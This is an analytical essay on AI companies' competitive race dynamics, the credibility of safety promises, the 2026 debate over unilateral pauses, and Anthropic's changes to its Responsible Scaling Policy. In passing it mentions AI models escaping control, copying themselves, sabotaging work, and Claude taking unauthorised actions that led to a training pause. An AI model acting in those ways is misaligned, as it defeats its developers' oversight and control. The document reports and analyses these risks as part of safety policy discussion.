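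They also questioned how much a company gains by being first. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some firms will hold back a release to learn from rivals' experience. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because they copy what the leader discovers. Without a finish line, a company that falls behind may be able to catch up, so losing its place would be less final than in the 2013 model.

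*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that resembles a stag hunt. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if it doesn't. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down or pausing if everyone else did. In the model, the outcome depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is willing to stop under some conditions. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster, and with a lot of trust they almost always stop.

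*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and a leader will slow down even against a rival that never does. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and a firm can't bring about restraint just by slowing down, because the result depends on whether its rival follows. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected discounted profit. That would deter a firm that cares only about profit, but a firm that cares about safety might accept so small a loss to find out whether its rival would respond.

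Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for longer, since a cheat can build up a larger lead before anyone notices. This suggests that companies should know more about each other, contrary to the 2013 model. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues have teams choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more afraid of losing. When firms can keep adjusting, that knowledge also lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. Real companies adjust constantly, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

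### Promises made for the moment of temptation

In all these models, restraint influences a rival only if the rival believes it will last. Economists have studied why such belief is hard to create. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't build dams to protect any. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

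Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is the best one when the planner makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when the government takes full account of the future at every stage. The government fails because people acted earlier on what they expected it to do later, and those actions can no longer be changed.

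A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose the promise brings a company benefits worth 3, because researchers join, officials hold off from imposing stricter rules and rivals feel less need to hurry. The company will lose 2 by keeping the promise, so it is worth making and leaves the company 1 ahead. But when the time comes to pause, the company already has the 3 and would be 2 better off breaking the promise. If outsiders foresee this, they won't give it the 3. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes how the public comes to dismiss such announcements as "cheap talk".

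A way out is to make the promise hard to break. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) with the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses also told the crew to ignore him if he begged for release, because he knew he would. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could leave a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would mail if they failed a drug test. Schelling had argued earlier that limiting one's own choices can also influence an opponent. The economist David Henderson points to a constitution and independent courts as ways to bind governments. AI companies have mostly not bound themselves in this way, since they can revise their own policies.

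The frontier argument is weak if it relies on the same temptation the promise was meant to guard against. A company gives up nothing by promising to stop at a dangerous capability while it has no model with that capability and no close rivals. The promise can affect what the company does only once stopping would put it at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is enough reason to drop the promise, the promise never constrained the company.

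One argument for relaxing a promise is that keeping it would be foolish after discovering that it rests on a mistake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. With Gan's numbers, the regulator must break one of these promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model's baseline assumes.

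One way to tell temptation from new information is to ask whether the company foresaw the pressure when it made the promise. If it did, the promise was meant to withstand that pressure. Otherwise, the company may have learned something that would have changed what it promised. By this test, competition alone is a poor reason for Anthropic to relax its policy, because it was already worried about falling behind when it announced its if-then commitments in 2023. A better reason is its discovery that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

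The test is less clear when a company foresaw competitive pressure but not how strong it would become. The exceptions in its original commitment can help here. A company that allowed itself to lower a safeguard under stated conditions had already thought about competition and decided how far it would give way. If it later widens the exception, it should be able to name something it didn't know at the time, and stronger competition will rarely qualify on its own.

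### Five companies that each think they are the safest

An honest company can still misjudge whether racing helps. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, considered people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects the rest. If each relies on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is good, because one overly optimistic person is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

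Suppose racing would do harm, and each of five careful companies has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That leaves about a 67% chance that at least one will race, and its rivals may then feel they have to follow. Companies that read the same research and hire from each other will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one will race. If they were always right or wrong together, it would be 20%.

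The beliefs behind the frontier argument are especially prone to this. If each of the five thinks it is the safest, at least four are wrong. A company that concludes the world needs it in front should therefore ask why others with similar evidence and motives have concluded the same about themselves. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests discussing such decisions with the others first, deciding as a group, or deferring to the group's view. Competitors can't always do that legally, but they can ask outsiders who have no stake in any one company. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more favourable to acting alone, and observes that people often bring up the curse to stop somebody else. A company could use it against a rival's decision to pause as easily as against a rival's decision to race. But a mistaken pause by one company is usually easier to reverse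 than a model's escape or a race that has sped up.

### Small concessions

Companies rarely relax their commitments all at once. If a company weakens a safeguard by 10% of its remaining strength ten times, it keeps about 35% of the original protection (0.9¹⁰), and more than half is gone after the seventh cut. The cuts also shrink, from 10 percentage points of the original strength in the first to less than 4 in the tenth. Someone who compares each new policy only with the last will therefore see the changes getting milder, even though most of the protection has disappeared.

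The arithmetic is a reason to compare each new version of a policy with the first version as well as the previous one, even though real safeguards don't shrink in equal steps and companies sometimes add new ones. It also fits the ratchet in the race model, where each cut is a reasonable response to a rival's last cut and no single decision looks like the point at which safety was lost.

Glover (1975) invented a case that shows what is wrong with judging each step alone. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats the lunch of one of its hundred inhabitants. Later they feel guilty and change their method, so that each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count and have to be added up, whether one person causes them or a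 hundred do. The same holds for a company that makes many small changes to its safety commitments and for an industry in which every company makes one.

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this reasoning in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

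If only the results matter, it seems that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't for what the other chemist does. He thought that a theory that tells George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever somebody worse would take his place treats him as a mere means of producing outcomes, and that George would lose his integrity by following it. By the same reasoning, a company that promises not to build something dangerous commits itself to what it will do, and a rival's plans don't cancel that commitment.

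Glover took the excuse more seriously. He thought anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to answer, and he had little sympathy for people who avoid doing wrong themselves when others suffer as a result. But judging by consequences means counting all of them, including the effect on what other people do next. George's refusal might encourage other chemists to refuse, and accepting might make the work look respectable or lead him to like it.

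George's case is also simpler than an AI company's. There is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the enthusiast out. A company that joins the race, or speeds up to stay in it, leaves the less careful company in place and gives it another competitor. George also knows who would take the job if he refused and how that person would behave, while a company is usually guessing about its rivals and has an interest in thinking badly of them.

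### What follows for the five premises

The race model supports the first premise, that a company loses its place by keeping a commitment, but the size of the effect depends on how much cutting corners helps a team win. In the two-team case, the team that insists on full safety wins 33% of the time instead of 50%. If µ is 0.5 instead of 1, which makes skimping on safety matter twice as much, that team wins only 15% of the time. The risk of disaster still falls, from 75% to 19%, because the rival responds. So even if a company would lose the lead by keeping a promise, breaking it may not make the world safer.

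The second premise is that being at the frontier brings influence. The models leave out most of the influence companies have in mind, such as persuading lawmakers or attracting researchers. They do include a company's influence on its rivals when it holds back and they believe it. This partly supports the premise, because a rival eases off only when a competitor it was worried about slows down. But a company has to give up some speed to use this influence, so it can't be a reason to go faster.

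Time inconsistency weakens the third premise, that the company will use its influence for safety. A plan to stay ahead now and use the lead for safety later is also a promise about how the company will act when tempted to do otherwise. If the company has just dropped one such promise because of competition, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next.

For the fourth premise to hold, the benefits must outweigh the harms by more than the break-even formula suggests. Rivals may use better safety methods to go faster, and a company that concludes its own racing is good for the world may be the one that has overestimated the benefits. In the stag hunt, lost trust can also abruptly change a rival's behavior, so a relaxation that looks small could end cooperation.

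Gan's model bears on the fifth premise, that no other way to keep the influence would sacrifice less. In the model, a common rule lowers the risk to 6%, compared with 57% when one company slows down alone. No company can impose such a rule on the others, but by these numbers, raising the chance of one by 27 percentage points would reduce the risk about as much as slowing down alone.

Even if all five premises were true, they would show at most that relaxing the promise leads to a better result. George's case raises doubt about whether that is enough to justify the company breaking its word. The answer depends on how much a promise counts apart from its results, and people who agree about every number in the formula can still disagree about that.

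## The dispute over whether one company should stop alone

A company that can't keep a promise without falling behind its rivals could still keep it, even if that means pausing. Premise 5 of the frontier argument assumes that keeping the promise would achieve less than relaxing it. In the autumn of 2026 several writers publicly debated this assumption, mostly on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Most of them would like the leading companies to pause together, but they disagree about what a careful company should do while the others keep going.

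### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

The dispute began on 31 October, when Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) sorted plans for surviving very powerful AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, to give researchers time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Plan C applies if the world never agrees to such a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can. When their systems are close to superintelligence, they would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, and use the time for alignment research. They would release the result at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up.

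Alexander calls this burning the lead. He thinks the companies should wait until late, because their researchers can then work with AI that is almost superintelligent and will learn more from it than from today's models. He admits the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause doesn't come in time.

Alexander uses the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the view that people, companies and countries must unilaterally stop building AI, with no plan for what happens if others carry on. On this view, worried employees should quit even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. Alexander objects that people who urge this are giving up the chance to carry out Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A.

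Nicholas Decker (2026), an economics blogger, agreed two days later in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of it. He argued that only a company with a lead and some market power can take precautions such as monitoring its models more closely during training or delaying when something looks risky. If the leaders paused now, he argued, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks that AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so a pause now would waste the lead. But if he is right about the three years, a company that loses a month of its lead now has plenty of time to regain it, and it may lose that month later even if it doesn't pause.

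In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that a global pause may never happen and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, but he doubted that every individual or group has to. He expected that reasonable calls to stop would, on balance, help even Plan C, though he was unsure. They could, for example, make it easier for a company's staff to insist that it spend its lead when the time comes. He also argued that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

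### A pause with a way out

On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. The company may stop only its frontier training runs, or also the smaller experiments meant to make later models more capable.

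The company defines the pause itself, in terms of its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and it disrupts the rest of the company less. The company also says it would like to work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition over time and make it fit their work too. Capabilities staff move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

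The company keeps earning money because product work continues. Alexander had made a similar point in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In it, a supporter of a pause explains that it would stop the training of new models while people went on using the existing ones. The opponent keeps misreading the proposed mutual pause as a unilateral one. Irving makes much the same complaint about *Against SURA*, saying that Alexander misread a proposed conditional pause as a permanent stop.

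Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a company leads by six months, and each month it spends on alignment near the end of the race lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that a joint pause would lower the risk by 5 points more than the company could by using its whole lead this way. If the company stops for good and nobody follows, it loses the lead and the 3-point reduction in risk that came with it, so stopping makes sense only if the chance that rivals join is above 37.5%. If it pauses for one month and then resumes, it can lose only 0.5 points, and a chance of about 9% is enough. Irving's transfer of staff lowers this threshold further. If a month of alignment work on today's models reduces the risk by 0.2 points, a failed one-month pause loses only 0.3 points, and the threshold falls to about 6%.

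The calculation leaves out the danger the company's own models add to the race, which is a reason to stop. It also leaves out the possibility that rivals would speed up if the leader stopped, which is a reason to continue.

A conditional pause also gives rivals a reason to respond that a permanent one does not. A company can keep training and benefit from a competitor's permanent absence. But if the competitor will resume in a month, a company that would prefer a joint pause, as Hassabis and Amodei have said they would, has to join before then or lose the chance of one. A rival that only wants to win would not join either kind of pause.

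The design works only if the company can start again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued that the industry could not, because AI progress in the short run depends on investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in which the field advanced only through slow improvements in computer chips. Three weeks earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) had argued that there was little risk of a stopped technology staying stopped for an extremely long time if it was as valuable as people say. She compared the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out for fear of never being warm again.

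Both were writing about a general halt to AI development. If a single company paused, investors would probably move their money to its rivals, which could hurt the company without hurting the industry. That is a problem for any company that depends on outside investors, and a good reason to announce in advance how long a pause will last.

### Every company's reason to win

The next two critics focused more on how a company justifies not pausing than on how a pause would work. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) under his LessWrong name on 19 November. He wrote that the heads of AI companies excuse their work by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He was unsure whether that could ever justify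 building something that threatens everyone, but he had no doubt that anyone who builds it also takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

Soares thinks that Amodei has failed in this duty, and cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to a former employee's resignation, and came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". An influential company that plays down the danger when millions are listening is wasting the influence that is supposed to justify its place at the frontier.

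The day before, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety had announced a joint statement making a similar charge. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

Anthropic has an answer to part of this, because Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. One interview is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. But Soares's standard is useful for premise 3 because it covers how a company uses its influence as well as whether it has any. By that standard, a company that has relaxed a promise to pause should be working hard and visibly for rules that would let it make the promise again.

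On 28 November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, addressed Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He reduced the plan to the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. He noted that an openly nationalistic case for winning the AI race has the same steps, although Alexander's version is far more thoughtful in tone.

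Buterin took his main objection from one of Alexander's essays of the 2010s. Alexander had written that asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, work better for people who are right, while symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for everybody. Unless people use the asymmetric kind, he wrote, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence". Racing to build AI is a symmetric weapon. A company's chance of winning depends on its chips, money and researchers, and careless companies can have all of those. Buterin added that in a typical conflict both sides may have good grounds for thinking they are right, so if each shows the other no mercy, together they can ruin the world.

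Like the unilateralist's curse, this objection makes a company's confidence in its own safety a poor reason to race, even though any particular company may be right that it is safer than its rivals.

Alexander replied on X. Pace (2026) reprinted the central part of the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and answered it on 3 December. Alexander said that his first choice was still a pause by everyone and his second a pause among the most careful companies, and he accepted that they might fail to arrange one. He rejected the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He said that war is evil, but that he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one country to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

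Ben Pace thought these comparisons left out the most important feature of the case. In one of his own comparisons, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough of them to threaten everybody, and a second starts its own stockpile to seize power before the first does. Pace asks whether a government that discovered both plans should reward the second country or punish it too. In another comparison, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

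The two sets of analogies differ over whether taking part endangers everyone. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy the world by defending the country, but a company that trains a powerful model may lose control of it, whatever its intentions. Pace's comparisons fit that risk better. Alexander's nuclear example comes closest to meeting the objection, since an arsenal also endangers its owner. But an unused arsenal deters attack, while a more capable AI model doesn't obviously deter a rival from training one. None of these comparisons covers the pause Irving described, which is more like offering a ceasefire that ends on a fixed date if the other side keeps shooting.

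### How long the lead would be

Plan C is worth little if the lead is short, according to one of the main objections in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which a pseudonymous LessWrong user posted on 29 November. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a single decisive act that would make the world safe.

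CA23 begins with six points in the strategy's favour. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other plans for it are fully worked out. The strategy might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power. Its models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

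The last two points, about influence, are also part of the frontier argument, and they are more persuasive coming from a critic. The second point helps Anthropic much less, because the company was founded on the belief that the risk is serious.

CA23 then argues that, as things stand, Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month. In the invented example above, one month of alignment research lowers the risk by 0.5 points, compared with 3 points for six months. A company with such a short lead gives up little by stopping, so even a permanent stop would be worthwhile if it had a 9% chance of bringing about a joint pause, down from 37.5% with a six-month lead. A short lead therefore weakens Alexander's case against stopping alone as well as his case for Plan C. But it may also make rivals less willing to join a pause, because a company three weeks behind can take first place within a month.

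Alexander's plan partly addresses this problem by having the careful companies stop together. If Anthropic and OpenAI did so, neither would have to worry about the other, and their shared lead would be the gap between them and the next company. But each must first accept that the other is careful enough to join it in stopping.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of the other companies. Viewing them more charitably would make its own speed harder to justify, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh noticed having the same bias, but recognised its full extent only after leaving. If Zarkesh is right, a company's distrust of its rivals makes it want to race and also shortens the lead it could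 share.

The letter also describes OpenAI acting without waiting for other companies, by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies normally guard these figures closely because they show how fast a model line is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, but concedes that OpenAI may expect to do well under a slowdown based on that measure. Publishing a number is a far smaller sacrifice than halting a training run, so if rivals respond with disclosures of their own, that will be only modest evidence that they would respond to a pause.

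### Knowing when to stop

Plan C depends on a company stopping when it has the most to gain from continuing. Alexander recognises this, and says his plan requires making sure that companies will use up their lead. Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead over competitors is the closest thing to a written version of this requirement. If CA23 is right about the size of the lead, that commitment may never apply.

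Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be at Anthropic for any decision that risked falling behind, but also credits the company with delaying its next frontier training run and moving many capability researchers to safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to train new frontier models at all. Both companies have already paused some training in response to specific problems. OpenAI did so over cybersecurity concerns (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*), and Anthropic did so after its model took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

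There might be no specific problem to signal that it is time for Plan C. A company would have to judge that its next model was close to superintelligence and that its rivals were, say, two months behind, and it could be badly wrong about either. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing for himself, distinguishes the ability to hold back AI development from the ability to tell how much risk it involves. Plan C needs both, because a company that is willing to stop but can't see the danger coming will stop too late.

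Irving made a similar point against the view that it is always easier to get companies to promise a conditional pause than to get them to pause. A company that has made such a promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he says companies tend not to do that. His own proposal has the same difficulty, because the company has to decide whether its pause has caused others to pause. A rival might cancel one large training run but continue its small experiments, or announce a pause it had already planned because it lacked chips.

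A company could reduce the ambiguity by naming a date in advance and listing what would count as a response, such as letting outside evaluators confirm that a rival's large training runs have stopped. Zarkesh expects that judgement calls will remain even with outside evaluators, so companies will still have to trust each other to keep to the spirit of an agreement. When the evidence is unclear, a company following either plan will probably go back to training. But under Irving's design it will already have stopped once, where outsiders could see it, while under Plan C they have to trust that it will stop later.

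## Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy

In the first versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic appeared to promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, after more than two years of smaller changes. It cited competition as the reason for the largest change, but for almost none of the others.

### An assurance about capabilities

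The first dispute was over whether Anthropic had ever promised not to push AI capabilities forward, as some people close to the company believed. According to accounts that circulated when Claude 3 came out, Dario Amodei had told Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic's written position was weaker. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, the company said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities.

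In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. A reader who took the assurance literally could conclude that Anthropic had broken it, but the word "meaningfully" is vague, and on many tests the new model was only slightly ahead of OpenAI's year-old GPT-4.

A critic who raised the matter with Anthropic employees later recalled that many of them denied the company had broken any promises. In almost every conversation, the critic wrote, they contrasted any vague promises about capabilities with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it helps explain why later changes to the RSP made people so angry.

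### The first policy and its exit clause

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In later versions, it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That description was still in version 2.2, which remained in force until February 2026.

Anthropic specified the safeguards for its lower safety levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In 2026, it said it had recognised that a company acting alone would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to put in place. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time they were needed. Anthropic had therefore promised from the beginning to stop unless it had safeguards that it suspected it couldn't build alone.

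Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to prepare safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR, the evaluation group he worked with, had advised companies to include an exception in case less careful developers rushed ahead.

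Williams and Freund traced how Anthropic broadened the conditions under which it could loosen its restrictions. Under version 1.0, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help to stop it. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then also put significant effort into urging the US government to regulate.

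An ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards could easily have triggered the second clause, but not the first. The policy therefore took competition into account sixteen months before version 3.0. Anthropic's changelog did not list the wider clause among the most notable changes in version 2.0, and many readers continued to think of the RSP as unconditional.

### Looser tests and a narrower threat

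Anthropic attributed the rest of version 2.0 to a year's experience. It also said in the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it had drawn on risk management in other industries where mistakes can do serious harm. It did not cite rivals as a reason for the changes to testing and safeguards.

Several of these changes made the policy less strict. Version 1.0 automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Version 2.0 instead required more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper copy on a model's answers, because it judged that these models were not yet dangerous enough. The critical comparison *Anthropic rewrote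 its RSP* points out that the old policy had covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from escaping by copying itself, while the new one covered only security against theft.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. It also began to require a positive argument that a model was well short of each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

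Anthropic published a list of the ways it had failed to follow version 1.0 to the letter. Besides running one evaluation three days late, it had replaced its specified autonomy tests without updating the policy and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the required safety buffer, meant to show that a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had put safety at much risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect the results. Its explanation, that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, is reasonable. Even so, Anthropic responded to missing its own requirement by replacing it with an easier one.

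In March 2025, version 2.1 removed a promise that drew less attention. Anthropic had committed to working out how it would test for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, so that it would not reach a dangerous capability before it knew how to recognise it. It dropped this commitment, saying that capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog records both the old promise and its replacement, but Anthropic mentioned only the replacement on its public page of updates.

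Version 2.2 followed two months later. Its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state, whereas the old standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, were more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model in any case.

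Even a company with no rivals could make that argument. Its weak point is the assumption that a thief would keep the model private. An employee who stole it and posted it online would give many people a copy without safeguards. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that people inside the company could read the ASL-3 security goal in two ways, either as an achievable but not very ambitious standard or as an ambitious one that was out of reach. The amendment moved the standard towards the achievable reading.

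### The reasons for version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the new policy's introduction, Anthropic wrote that it had previously committed to making the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but that the total risk is what matters to society. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study safety or help the public.

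This is the frontier argument, and the first two of its five premises are easy to recognise. But Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", although it was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore acting on a forecast, since no promise in the RSP had yet threatened its place at the frontier. In the announcement, it said that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost.

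The announcement gives three reasons why the higher levels would be different. First, Anthropic's tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

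To illustrate the last point, Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND, which says that its highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop the most capable intelligence services when a theft is their top priority. But the security that Anthropic turned from a commitment into a recommendation was roughly SL4, one level lower, so RAND's statement doesn't establish that Anthropic could not have met the requirement it dropped. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect them from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think it would be good for Anthropic to slow down this much. So at least part of the difficulty was that Anthropic could not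 meet the requirement at the speed it wanted to go, and the case for that speed depends on the frontier argument.

Karnofsky also described a problem that has less to do with rivals, which is that everyone involved has a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if the finding would force the company to stop. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a much higher threshold.

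The timing looks bad, but two facts count in Anthropic's favour. It was already publishing reports on the danger of sabotage by its newest models, although it did not think they had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had also been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6. The incentive problem he describes is real, and a monopolist would have it too. But a company could also solve it while keeping the duty to stop, by letting an outside body decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

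Karnofsky argued against a company pausing alone because, in the political climate of early 2026, he expected a company that stopped and raised the alarm to look deluded, and its rivals to gain energy, money and recruits. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to hold back together, because he thought some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as their opportunity. He also thought a company proposing a draw is more credible when it is leading than when it is losing. He allowed that stopping alone might be right in future circumstances, but did not think anyone could define those circumstances well enough to commit to stopping in advance.

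Anthropic had a less drastic option, which was to keep the old policy and use its exit clause if a less careful rival forced it to choose. Karnofsky conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because the old requirements were already distorting the company's work by directing effort at standards it could not reach. This is only a partial answer, because Anthropic could have changed what its teams worked on first and kept the promise to pause until a rival actually put it under pressure. The fifth premise, that no less drastic course would preserve the company's influence, is therefore doubtful in the case where Anthropic used the argument most openly.

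### What became weaker and what became stronger

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both for four capabilities.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
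| Help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
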